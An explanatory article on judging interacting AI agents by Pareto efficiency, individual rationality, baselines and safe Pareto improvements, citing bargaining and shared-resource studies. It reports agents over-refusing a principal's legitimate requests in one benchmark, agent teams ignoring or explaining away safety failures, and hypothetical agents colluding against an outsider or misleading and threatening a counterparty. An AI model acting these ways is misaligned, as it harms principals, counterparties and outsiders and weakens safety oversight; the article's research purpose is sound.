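# Pareto Efficiency, Surplus and Fairness as Safety Criteria for Interacting AI Agents

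## Agents, principals and what a safety criterion must judge

Pareto efficiency, surplus and distributive fairness are standards that economists use to judge outcomes that affect several parties. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no feasible alternative would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. Surplus is the value that a deal creates beyond what the parties would have had without it, and economists measure both its size and who receives it. Distributive fairness means that gains and losses are divided according to a stated rule of justice, such as equal shares. Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers have begun to apply these standards to AI agents that bargain, share resources and make deals for different people, because such agents can produce a bad joint result even when a developer would find nothing wrong with any of them alone.

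Delegated bargaining of this kind already happens. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) lists several products that deal with other people on a user's behalf, including Pine AI (Li's company), which disputes bills by phone, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses to ask about prices. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees without getting their approval for the deals.

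### The parties and their interests

An *agent* is an AI system that chooses actions, usually on someone's behalf. The *principal* is the individual, group or other entity an agent acts for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report that classifies the ways groups of AI systems can fail, uses the term in this sense. The *counterparty* is the party on the other side of a deal, and an *outsider* is anyone the deal affects who has no agent in it. In Li and Shi's example of a used-car sale, the seller is the principal and the buyer is the counterparty. The seller tells her agent to ask for $15,000, to accept no less than $12,000, and not to reveal that minimum or her eagerness to sell to the buyer.

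A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party, judged by that party's own preferences. It doesn't have to be money. *Evaluating outcomes*, part of CORE Econ's economics textbook, explains that people are better off with an outcome if they prefer it, and that a buyer may well prefer a more expensive car that arrives on Monday to a cheaper one that arrives in a month.

Counting gains and losses also requires a *baseline*, the outcome they are measured against. In bargaining, this is often what each party has if they make no deal. Suppose keeping the car is worth $12,000 to the seller and owning it is worth $14,000 to a buyer. A sale at $13,500 then puts the seller $1,500 above her baseline and the buyer $500 above his. More generally, if party *i* has payoff *uᵢ* and baseline *dᵢ*, its gain is *uᵢ* − *dᵢ*, and a negative gain is a loss.

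The buyer and seller both prefer any price between $12,000 and $14,000 to no sale, but each extra dollar the seller receives is one the buyer pays. An interaction like this, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict, is *mixed-motive*. Hammond and colleagues think that virtually all real-world strategic interactions of interest are mixed-motive. They expect the same of interactions among well-aligned agents, since an agent that faithfully represents its user also represents that user's disagreements with other people.

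It is not always obvious whether an interaction is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is always the other's loss. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models haggle over real products such as cars and electronic devices, and they describe the negotiation as zero-sum. That is true of the price once a sale is certain, but not of the negotiation as a whole, because both sides lose when a sale that would have benefited both falls through.

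The number of principals also matters. *MPAC* (2026), which proposes a protocol for coordinating agents with different owners, classes a session as multi-principal when two or more independent principals each have an agent in it and none has authority over the others' agents. A company that runs nine agents on one project can settle their disputes by overruling any of them. When a buyer's agent and a seller's agent disagree, neither principal can overrule the other's agent, so the dispute ends only if the principals agree or have settled in advance on a policy or an arbiter.

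### Why testing agents one at a time is not enough

Most safety methods apply to a single system. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its outputs and test its answers. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) calls such techniques "pointwise" because they govern how one instance responds to one input. They do not ensure that several instances will behave well together, as a small driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues illustrates. They fine-tuned one GPT-3.5 model on American conventions, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which drivers pull over to the left. Each model would presumably drive correctly in its own country, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the specialised training. Testing either model alone could not have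 revealed this failure, because it arose from the combination of the two. These models are old, so the result does not show how often current agents would clash.

The two driving models at least had the same goal. When agents serve different principals, each can do what its own principal wants and the result may still be wasteful. Some of the negotiations that Zhu and colleagues ran reached the 30-round limit with neither a deal nor a refusal, typically because the buyer's agent, which had been instructed to press for a discount, kept doing so after the seller's agent had named its lowest price.

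An agent that serves its user faithfully can also leave the counterparty worse off. In the same experiments, DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger negotiators, paid 14% less on average when it bought from a seller's agent running on the much weaker GPT-3.5 than when it bought from a copy of itself. An evaluator who tested DeepSeek-R1 alone would have recorded only that it bought cheaply. Such an agent may also harm people who are not party to any deal. Hammond and colleagues give the low-stakes example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, which helps the user but inconveniences everyone else.

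Some bad outcomes start with an agent that fails its own principal. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses the existing term "agency loss" for the gap between what a principal intended and what the system did. Zhu and colleagues observed this gap in agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, which broke the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases and sold below the seller's cost in about 8%. The best models did either in well under 1%. An evaluator can look for agency loss by testing one agent against a scripted counterparty, as Li and Shi did in PrincipalBench, a set of 75 multi-turn test cases. The cases test whether an agent reveals its principal's secrets, gives way under pressure or refuses its principal's legitimate requests. Of 13 models, nine caused harm in at most about 20% of runs; three did so in more than half, almost entirely by refusing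 too much.

PrincipalBench is a good test of loyalty, which is a large part of what anyone would want from an agent, but its score does not include the counterparty's payoff. Third parties appear only in cases about keeping their information confidential. An agent could therefore pass every item and still press a ruinous contract on the counterparty.

The evidence so far suggests that a model's single-agent score is a poor guide to how it behaves in a group, even when the agents share a goal and a principal. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports that, over 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with safety guidelines, groups of agents achieved better business results than single agents but followed the guidelines less closely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines how this gap varies between models.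 In one task, either a single agent or a team of nine built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set a safety goal (catch at least 95% of cases) and a cost goal, and no program could meet both. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, it was about one point lower. On a different task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models.

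Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole system for safety failures, and more likely to ignore or explain away the ones they found. All the agents had the same principal, so these results bear only indirectly on bargaining. Still, they make it hard to argue that good behaviour in a single agent carries over to a group by default, and conflicting interests are unlikely to make a group's behaviour easier to predict.

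*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) also argues, on theoretical grounds, that safety is not compositional, meaning that agents that can each be proven safe separately may still behave unsafely as a group. Its results concern the worst case, so they show that dangerous combinations can exist but not how common they are. The paper counts an agent as unsafe if it ever runs a program from a set of dangerous programs. It takes that set as given because it considers deciding what is dangerous more an ethical and philosophical problem than a computational one. Applying this definition to deals between agents therefore requires a way to tell bad outcomes from good ones.

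### What a criterion is for

A contract and a transcript record what two agents did. Whether they did well is a question of values, as CORE Econ stresses, and a criterion is a rule for answering it. Such a rule has at least three uses in AI safety.

Evaluators can use a safety criterion to score tests in which agents interact. Hammond and colleagues suggest that such evaluations could inform decisions about which systems to restrict, but they add that rival developers would need to coordinate on the testing and might be reluctant to do so for commercial reasons. Developers can also train agents to meet the criterion by rewarding outcomes that satisfy it. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) have improved cooperation in simple games by giving agents an aversion to unequal results. Operators can use the criterion to set limits in deployment. Stock exchanges already halt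 trading automatically when prices move too sharply, and a marketplace for agents could similarly hold any contract that breaches a set rule until a person has reviewed it.

A criterion must meet different requirements in each of these uses. In a simulation, the experimenter writes the instructions for both sides, so they know what each outcome is worth to each side. The operator of a live marketplace may see only offers and prices. In training, the criterion becomes a target, so if it leaves out a party, the agents can raise their score at that party's expense.

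### What a criterion has to fix

Before applying a safety criterion, people have to decide whose payoffs count. A loyalty test includes one principal's payoff, while most bargaining theory includes those of the negotiating parties. Franco and Gershenson describe how Alice and Bob may agree that a program is safe because neither notices any direct effect, when it actually harms Eve. The harm will not appear in a calculation that omits Eve's payoff, however accurate Alice's and Bob's payoffs are.

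Whether a deal counts as a gain or a loss can depend on the baseline. Zhu and colleagues measured what a weak agent costs its user against the price that two equally strong agents reached. By that standard, a buyer with a GPT-3.5 agent overpaid a DeepSeek-R1 seller by about 2%. But the same buyer got an average of 3% off the retail price, and anyone willing to pay full price was better off than with no deal. Both comparisons are correct, so a criterion needs to specify which one it uses.

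A criterion must also take account of which outcomes were feasible, since agents can be faulted for missing a better result only if it was available. Zhu and colleagues included a setting in which the buyer's budget was 80% of the seller's wholesale cost. No price could satisfy both limits, so the right choice was to walk away. A rule that treated every failed negotiation as waste would penalise agents for doing so.

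A criterion that is easy to state in terms of true payoffs may be very hard to check from a chat log and a final price. A competent agent keeps the most important numbers, such as the seller's minimum of $12,000, to itself. *MPAC* adds that agents of different principals may have an incentive to misreport. Even laboratory figures can be uncertain. Zhu and colleagues could not look up wholesale costs, so they had GPT-4o estimate them.

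### A worked case

A buyer's agent, A, and a seller's agent, B, are negotiating a supply contract. Its terms cover quality, delivery and price, so they affect how much value the deal creates and who receives it. They can also affect an outsider, C. The negotiation can end in six ways.

| Outcome | A (buyer) | B (seller) | C (outsider) | Behaviour that leads to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | The agents fail to agree, or one of them walks away. |
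| Stalled | 20 | 20 | 0 | Both hold out for so long that they settle late, on a minimal contract. |
| Balanced | 50 | 50 | 0 | The agents share enough information to find good terms and split the gains evenly. |
| Lopsided | 95 | 15 | 0 | A is the stronger negotiator and pushes B close to its limit. |
| Losing | 130 | −10 | 0 | A pressures or misleads B into a contract that costs the seller more than it brings in. |
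| Collusive | 70 | 70 | −60 | A and B agree on terms that pass a cost on to C. |

The columns for A and B give the payoffs of their principals, since the agents have nothing at stake. No deal is the baseline, so its row contains only zeros. The six rows are the only feasible outcomes. The last row is named after *collusion*, which means cooperation between agents when they are meant to compete.

The Losing outcome can occur even if B is loyal. If A overstates how much the buyer will order, B can follow its instructions exactly and still sign a contract that loses the seller money. Neither principal would have grounds to complain about the Collusive outcome, which pays each of them 20 more than the Balanced outcome does.

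The payoffs are comparable across all three parties, so a loss of 10 is as large for the seller as for C. This is a strong assumption in practice. Anyone who adds the columns together relies on it, but it is harmless for a criterion that only compares each party's own payoffs across outcomes.

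## Pareto efficiency as a test for conflict

Hammond and colleagues define conflict between AI agents in terms of Pareto efficiency, which is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923).

### Dominance, improvement and the frontier

Let *uᵢ*(*x*) be the payoff of party *i* in outcome *x*. Outcome *x* *Pareto-dominates* outcome *y* if *uᵢ*(*x*) ≥ *uᵢ*(*y*) for every party *i* and *uᵢ*(*x*) > *uᵢ*(*y*) for at least one party. A *Pareto improvement* is a change from an outcome to one that dominates it. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no feasible outcome dominates it, and the *Pareto frontier* is the set of all Pareto-efficient outcomes.

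In the supply contract, moving from Stalled to Balanced is a Pareto improvement, because the buyer and the seller each go from 20 to 50 while C stays at 0. The criterion does not rank Balanced against Lopsided, because moving to Lopsided drops the seller from 50 to 15, and moving back drops the buyer from 95 to 50.

### Conflict, miscoordination and collusion

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome of a mixed-motive interaction that does not lie on the Pareto frontier. Wars and lawsuits usually qualify, since the two sides could in principle have agreed on the same result and avoided the losses from fighting. Overfishing that exhausts a fishery usually qualifies too, even if the people who fish there are not hostile to one another. In the supply contract, No deal and Stalled both count as conflict.

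*Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it, as the two driving models did. Parties with identical preferences rank all outcomes the same way, so the frontier contains only the outcomes they all like best. Miscoordination is therefore also a failure to reach the frontier, but the parties' preferences do not conflict.

*Collusion* is different because Hammond and colleagues define it as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, so whether agents are colluding depends on what people wanted them to do. Two sellers that jointly raise their prices may well be on the Pareto frontier if we count only the sellers.

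Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where the agents' objectives work against the result people want, so more capable agents may produce worse outcomes.

### The case for the test

The main attraction of the Pareto criterion is that it does not require comparing one party's payoff with another's. An evaluator needs to know only how each party ranks the outcomes. Multiplying all the seller's payoffs in the supply contract by 1,000 would not change which outcomes are Pareto efficient. This helps when agents bargain over things that have no common price, such as faster delivery for one side and a longer notice period for the other.

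The criterion also rests on a value judgement that few people would dispute. When two agents settle on Stalled although Balanced was available, both principals have reason to complain. An evaluator can call that a failure without judging how the agents should have divided the gains.

This argument supports moving to an outcome that dominates the current one, and not every point on the frontier does. Lopsided is on the frontier and Stalled is not, but the seller would refuse to switch from Stalled to Lopsided because it would get 15 instead of 20.

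### How self-interest leads away from the frontier

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of how agents can each serve their own principal well and still fall short of the Pareto frontier. In CORE Econ's version, two farmers, Anil and Bala, each choose between integrated pest control and a pesticide called Toxic Tide. Anil's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bala uses pest control | Bala uses Toxic Tide |
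|---|---|---|
| **Anil uses pest control** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Anil uses Toxic Tide** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Bala does, Anil gets 1 more by using Toxic Tide than by using pest control. The same is true for Bala, so both use Toxic Tide and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had used pest control. This is the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-efficient. Two AI advisers, each giving its own farmer sound individual advice, would lead them to this same outcome.

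Shared resources create a similar problem for larger groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of many assistants using the same online service. Each can send as many requests as its user wants, but if too many do so, the service slows down for everyone.

One game in their study models this with a stock that *n* agents draw on for 20 rounds. In each round, an agent either holds back and takes 1/(2*n*) of the stock, or extracts intensively and takes 1/*n*. If everyone holds back, half the stock remains and grows back to full capacity. If everyone extracts intensively, nothing remains and the stock cannot recover. Over the 20 rounds, each agent earns 40 units if all hold back, and 4 if all extract intensively from the start.

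Under the same formulas, restraint is hard to sustain. If one agent always extracts intensively while the rest hold back, it earns about 46 in a group of four and the others earn about 23 each. In a group of 256, it earns nearly 80 and the others just under 40 each. A single agent therefore gains more by defecting in a larger group, and each of the others loses less, as long as few agents defect.

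Willis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for this game and two related ones. They asked for half of the strategies to be collectively minded and half selfish. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who were doing better. In larger groups, the population moved towards mostly selfish strategies and low total payoffs. The simulation shows where imitation pushes a population, but not how fast a real one would get there. Its agents also could not communicate or identify one another, which ruled out many of the ways people sustain cooperation.

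### Applying the test to the supply contract

The table shows which outcomes of the supply contract are Pareto-efficient, first with all three parties counted and then with only the two principals.

| Outcome (A, B, C) | A, B and C counted | Only A and B counted |
|---|---|---|
| No deal (0, 0, 0) | Fails: Stalled, Balanced and Lopsided dominate it | Fails: Collusive dominates it too |
| Stalled (20, 20, 0) | Fails: Balanced dominates it | Fails: Collusive dominates it too |
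| Balanced (50, 50, 0) | Passes | Fails: Collusive dominates it |
| Lopsided (95, 15, 0) | Passes | Passes |
| Losing (130, −10, 0) | Passes | Passes |
| Collusive (70, 70, −60) | Passes | Passes |

Four of the six outcomes pass when C is counted. Losing passes because every alternative gives the buyer less than 130, and Collusive passes because every alternative gives the seller less than 70. Leaving C out makes the test worse, because Balanced then fails. An evaluator who used this version would penalize agents for not passing a cost on to an outsider.

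Losing does not fit any of the three definitions of failure. It is not miscoordination, because the agents have different goals. It is not conflict, because the outcome lies on the Pareto frontier, and it is not collusion, because the agents did not work together against anyone. Hammond and colleagues discuss deception, which can cause such an outcome, but they treat it as a risk factor rather than a failure mode.

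### What the test leaves open

Pareto efficiency places no limit on how unequally the parties divide the gains. CORE Econ illustrates this with a distribution of food that leaves some people overfed and others starving. The distribution is Pareto-efficient as long as all the food is eaten by people who enjoy it even a little, because feeding the starving would mean taking food from one of them. Lopsided is Pareto-efficient for the same reason, since any change that helps the seller would make the buyer worse off.

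Dominance also leaves most pairs of outcomes unranked. The six outcomes of the supply contract form 15 pairs, and with C counted, dominance ranks only four of them. It does not even rank Losing below No deal, because the buyer prefers Losing. If one agent usually produces Balanced outcomes and another usually produces Lopsided ones, the criterion gives a developer no reason to deploy the first.

Whether an outcome is efficient also depends on which outcomes are listed as feasible. When C counts, only Balanced dominates Stalled. If Balanced was infeasible, perhaps because the agents had no safe way to share the information it requires, then Stalled was efficient. Adding an option can make an efficient outcome inefficient. If the payoffs were in dollars and the buyer could make a side payment, paying the seller $40 under the Lopsided terms would leave each side with $55, and Balanced would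 no longer be efficient.

Finally, an outcome can pass the test even though it leaves someone worse off, as Losing and Collusive both do. The test compares an outcome only with the feasible alternatives, so ruling out losses also requires comparing it with a baseline. Failing the test is therefore strong evidence of a problem, provided the list of alternatives is right, but passing is weak evidence that there is none.

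### Experiments on shared resources

Most tests of whether language models reach the Pareto frontier use shared resources, where a better outcome is easy to identify by arithmetic. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim. In its fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons, but the fishery collapses if less than 5 tons are left. The agents can take 10 tons each every month without shrinking the stock, which comes to 120 tons each over a year. If they empty the lake in the first month, they average 20 tons each and get nothing more.

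Of the 15 models in the study, GPT-4o did best. Across the fishing scenario and two others with the same arithmetic, its agents kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs and collected an average of 66 units each out of a possible 120. Agents running on Claude 3 Haiku never got past the first month and collected 20 units each. Their shares were almost as equal as those of GPT-4o's agents, so a measure of equality alone would hardly have separated the two models. Measuring survival alone would also miss inefficiency, because agents can keep the lake stocked but waste some of what it could provide by catching too little. GPT-4 Turbo's agents sometimes argued for limits below the sustainable level.

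Many of these failures look more like poor foresight than rivalry. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch on their own, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. They also added a reminder to each agent's memory that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. This prolonged survival by four months on average and raised each agent's total by 29 units. Hammond and colleagues' definition counts a depleted lake as conflict whether the agents were greedy or miscalculated, although the remedies would be quite different.

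The models in that study are long out of date, but newer ones still deplete shared resources under some conditions. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran 180 simulations with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. In each, four copies of one model acted as households that produce electricity by day and draw on a shared reserve at night. The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply running and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for the whole group. The agents could not communicate.

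All three models preserved the reserve when it could replenish itself fast enough to meet demand. When demand exceeded the maximum replenishment rate by 20%, the agents emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs at low reasoning effort. They could have avoided this by cutting flexible demand or contributing more of their daytime surplus. Higher reasoning effort greatly reduced the shortfall for Gemini but did not help the other two models.

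To find out whether a better outcome was feasible, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated the policy that a planner would choose for the whole group. That policy sustained the reserve in every condition. They also modeled households that each cared only about themselves, and these too sustained the reserve in every condition, provided they gave enough weight to the future. When the households discounted later rounds more steeply, they drained the reserve much as the language models had. Self-interest alone therefore did not force the depletion. Since the four agents had identical needs, all of them would probably have gained from avoiding it, at least over a long enough period.

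*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) studies a resource that never runs out but can serve only a few users at a time, such as bandwidth. The study included 43 runs with 154 agent instances in total. In each round, three or four agents independently decided whether to request one unit, and the system could supply one or two. An agent scored +1 if it requested a unit and the system was not overloaded, or if it stayed out and the system was overloaded. Otherwise it scored −1.

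As a benchmark, Mori and Johnson used a random rule under which each of *N* agents makes a request with probability *C*/*N*, where *C* is the capacity, so average demand equals capacity. With four agents and two units, this rule overloads the system in 31.25% of rounds. Small language models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and larger ones, including GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 72.5%.

A round can avoid overload and still be inefficient, however. Under this scoring, a round with four agents and two units is Pareto-efficient only if exactly two agents make a request. Both of them then score +1, whereas any other number of requests leaves at most one agent with +1. The random rule produces an efficient round only 37.5% of the time. The larger models did worse, since they overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, so at most 27.5% of their rounds were efficient. The smaller models may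 have done slightly better or worse than the random rule.

With three agents and one unit, an overloaded round can be efficient. If two agents request the unit, the third scores +1 for staying out, and no possible result gives +1 to more than one agent. The scores leave out the harm overload does to whoever runs the system or depends on it, just as the two-party version of the supply contract leaves out C. An efficient result can also divide access very unequally. If the same two of four agents took both units in every round, every round would be efficient.

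Size may not explain the gap between large and small models, because the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities the researchers assigned to the agents. Groups of three "optimists" overloaded a single unit of capacity in 89% of rounds, while "risk-averse" groups did so in 25%, about the same as the random rule. Mori and Johnson suggest that agents that reason alike tend to make requests at the same time. But the optimists made requests in about nine rounds out of ten, which is enough to overload the system even if they chose independently.

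Letting agents make their own rules can help, but only when there is enough for everyone. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents in a GovSim fishery wrote and voted on their own rules. When fish were abundant, this raised the whole group's survival rate by 22.5 percentage points, but the advantage disappeared when scarcity was fatal. In the harshest setting, the harvest could not support all five agents, so any rule about catches alone would have left someone without enough. The Pareto criterion gives the agents no way to decide who that should be.

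## Leaving no one worse off: baselines, threats and safe Pareto improvements

Efficiency alone does not rule out Losing or Collusive. Bargaining theory has a separate test for losses, whose result depends on the baseline chosen.

### Individual rationality

An outcome *x* is *individually rational* for party *i* if *uᵢ*(*x*) ≥ *dᵢ*, where *dᵢ* is that party's baseline. The name reflects the idea that a self-interested party would not agree to less than it could have without an agreement. For the supply contract, the table applies this test, with No deal as the baseline, alongside the efficiency test.

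| Outcome (A, B, C) | Pareto-efficient? | Individually rational for all three? |
|---|---|---|
| No deal (0, 0, 0) | No | Yes |
| Stalled (20, 20, 0) | No | Yes |
| Balanced (50, 50, 0) | Yes | Yes |
| Lopsided (95, 15, 0) | Yes | Yes |
| Losing (130, −10, 0) | Yes | No: B loses 10 |
| Collusive (70, 70, −60) | Yes | No: C loses 60 |

An outcome can pass one test and fail the other. Stalled is a Pareto improvement on No deal, but it is inefficient because both principals could have had more. Losing is efficient, even though the seller would have done better to walk away. Only Balanced and Lopsided pass both tests.

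Bargaining theorists normally apply individual rationality only to parties who can refuse a deal. C has no agent in the negotiation and cannot refuse, so Collusive would pass a test applied only to A and B.

Checking individual rationality, like checking Pareto efficiency, does not involve comparing one party's payoff with another's. But it requires knowing what each party would have without the deal, and a competent agent keeps that information to itself.

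### Four possible baselines

No deal is the natural baseline for two strangers, but agents often bargain from a different one. The next table keeps the outcomes of the supply contract and changes only the baseline. In the status quo row, the two firms already have a contract on the Stalled terms and are negotiating its replacement. In the default play row, the agents, left to themselves, would be equally likely to end up at Lopsided or No deal. The fair starting point is an equal split, as in Balanced.

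| Baseline | Payoffs (A, B, C) | Outcomes that leave no one worse off |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0, 0, 0 | No deal, Stalled, Balanced, Lopsided |
| Status quo | 20, 20, 0 | Stalled, Balanced |
| Expected default play | 47.5, 7.5, 0 | Balanced, Lopsided |
| Fair starting point | 50, 50, 0 | Balanced |

Lopsided passes under two of these baselines and fails under the other two. A seller with no existing contract gains 15 from it, but a seller that already earns 20 loses 5.

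A no-deal baseline is easy to meet, because a party with poor alternatives gains from almost any terms. A status quo baseline protects existing arrangements, including unfair ones. If the old contract had been Lopsided, a move to Balanced would count as harming the buyer. A fair baseline avoids both problems, but people must first agree on what is fair, and that choice largely determines which deals count as leaving someone worse off.

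Expected default play is the relevant baseline for a developer who wants to know whether new instructions for the agents would help everyone. This baseline includes any advantage one agent has over the other. If the buyer's agent were certain to get the Lopsided terms, Lopsided would be the only one of the six outcomes that left no one worse off.

The parties may also disagree about what the default is. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose whether to dare or swerve. Each most wants to dare while the other swerves, and both do badly if both dare. Letting a coin toss decide who swerves seems better for both than a crash, but neither player will see it as an improvement if each expects the other to swerve. A player might also pretend to expect this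 in order to get better terms.

### How a threat moves the baseline

A party can also change the baseline on purpose. Suppose the buyer's agent threatens to flood the seller's ordering system with fake requests unless the seller signs the Losing contract. The flood would cost the seller 30 and the buyer 5. Refusing now leaves the seller with −30 instead of 0, so signing makes the seller 20 better off than refusing, and the buyer 135 better off. The Losing contract now passes both tests, although it is just as bad for the seller as before. Paying a ransom counts as an improvement for the same reason.

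The usual definition in game theory does not solve this problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a result individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it can guarantee itself. If the buyer can do its damage whatever the seller does, the seller can guarantee itself no more than −30, even if nobody has made a threat.

An evaluator could instead measure from what the victim would have had without the threat. This returns the seller's baseline to 0, so Losing fails the test again. But the evaluator then needs a way to tell threats from ordinary bargaining. A buyer that says it will go to another supplier is also warning of a consequence, but doing so would only return the seller to No deal. The fake requests would leave the seller worse off than No deal and cost the buyer money, so the buyer's only reason to threaten them is to pressure the seller.

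That distinction handles most cases but not all. A supplier that threatens to sue over an unpaid invoice is also threatening to spend money on making someone else worse off, but few people would call that extortion, because the customer owes the money. A baseline without threats therefore depends on a view about what each party is entitled to.

Another answer is to change how agents respond to threats. If the seller's agent never gave in to such threats, and the buyer's agent knew this, making one would gain the buyer nothing. But if the buyer's agent does not know or believe this, it may make the threat and carry it out, leaving both firms worse off than under No deal.

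### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, propose a way to improve on default play without predicting it. In their setting, principals delegate a game to agents they trust to play well, but the principals cannot predict the result. They therefore look for new instructions under which every result the agents might have reached by default corresponds to one that is at least as good for every principal.

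Let Γ be the original game, Γˢ the game that the new instructions create, and Π(Γ) the outcome when the agents play Γ. The new instructions are a *safe Pareto improvement* if, with certainty, *uᵢ*(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *uᵢ*(Π(Γ)) for every principal *i*. Here *uᵢ* is principal *i*'s true payoff, even if the agents' instructions are to pursue something else.

In their main example, the Demand Game, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each must choose whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert or yield it. Aliceland's payoff comes first in each cell.

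| | Bobbesia: army, demand | Bobbesia: army, yield | Bobbesia: no army, demand | Bobbesia: no army, yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: army, yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: no army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland: no army, yield** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Both options with an army beat both options without one, whatever the other country does. The agents will therefore raise armies by default, and the result will be one of the four cells in the top left, where one country gets the desert, both yield, or both demand it and fight a war. Even very capable agents can end up at war, because each side reasonably hopes that the other will yield. If both countries expect to win the desert, each expects a payoff of 2. No agreement could give both that much, since the payoffs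 in a cell never add up to more than 2.

The countries can still avoid war. They tell their agents not to raise an army, which leaves the four cells in the bottom right, and to treat a double demand there as if it paid −3 each, like a war, although it really pays 1 each. The agents now face the same payoffs as in the top left. If they play both games the same way, the countries' true payoffs are as follows.

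| What the agents choose | Default, with armies | New instructions, without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without estimating how likely war was, each country can tell that the new instructions won't leave it worse off. If each agent would have demanded the desert with probability 1/4, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the chance of war would have been 1/16, and the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. Other probabilities would change the size of the gain.

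The false payoff of −3 is essential. If the agents acted on the true payoffs, demanding would be the better choice whatever the other did, so both would demand and each country would get 1. A country that would have won the desert by default would then be worse off, with 1 instead of 2.

Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other's, because if Aliceland alone gave up its army, Bobbesia could raise one and get 5, leaving Aliceland with −5. Each country therefore tells its agent to play the new game only if the other agent has the same instructions, and otherwise to raise an army and demand the desert. In the journal version of the paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that principals can support any safe Pareto improvement with such conditional instructions, so that no principal gains by deviating alone. The proof requires that default play give each principal at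 least its threat point, the lowest payoff the others could hold it to.

The firms in the supply contract could similarly agree to sign the minimal Stalled contract whenever their agents fail to reach a deal, and instruct the agents to bargain as if failure still paid nothing. Each firm would then gain 20 when the agents failed to agree, and the other outcomes would stay the same. But if the agents took the fallback into account, the seller's agent would turn down Lopsided, because it pays the seller 15 and failure would pay 20. The buyer could then do worse than it would have without the fallback.

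The same idea can limit the damage from threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, describes giving an agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that its principal does not otherwise care about. For example, the seller's agent might care about a worthless digital token and give in to a threat to delete it as often as to an equally credible threat against the ordering system. If threatening the token is slightly easier, the buyer's agent will do that instead. When the seller's agent refuses and the buyer's agent carries out the threat, only the token is lost. Failed extortion then does less damage, but extortion is no less profitable, since the seller's agent gives in as often as before.

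### What the agents have to be like

The argument makes two assumptions about how agents play. First, they never choose a strictly dominated option (one that is worse than some other option whatever the other side does), and removing such options does not change how they play. Second, once the dominated options are gone, they play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are *isomorphic* if their options match one to one and each player's payoffs differ only in scale and starting point, as when someone converts dollars to euros and adds a fixed fee.

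Game theorists widely accept the assumption about dominated options, but the one about isomorphic games is easier to doubt. Thomas Schelling's work on focal points suggests that people often coordinate on an option that stands out because of its name or context, neither of which the payoffs capture. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters belongs in the description of the game, but they leave it out of their model.

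This objection could be serious for language models, which receive their instructions in words. An agent might be more willing to demand a desert by sending a diplomat than by sending an army, even if it has been told to value the results the same way. The new instructions could then change who gets the desert, and one country might end up worse off. An experimenter could check for this by having the same agents play both versions.

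Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that the agents have no conflicting interests of their own and cannot make further commitments while they play. If an agent misreads its instructions or serves some other aim, the two games might no longer match.

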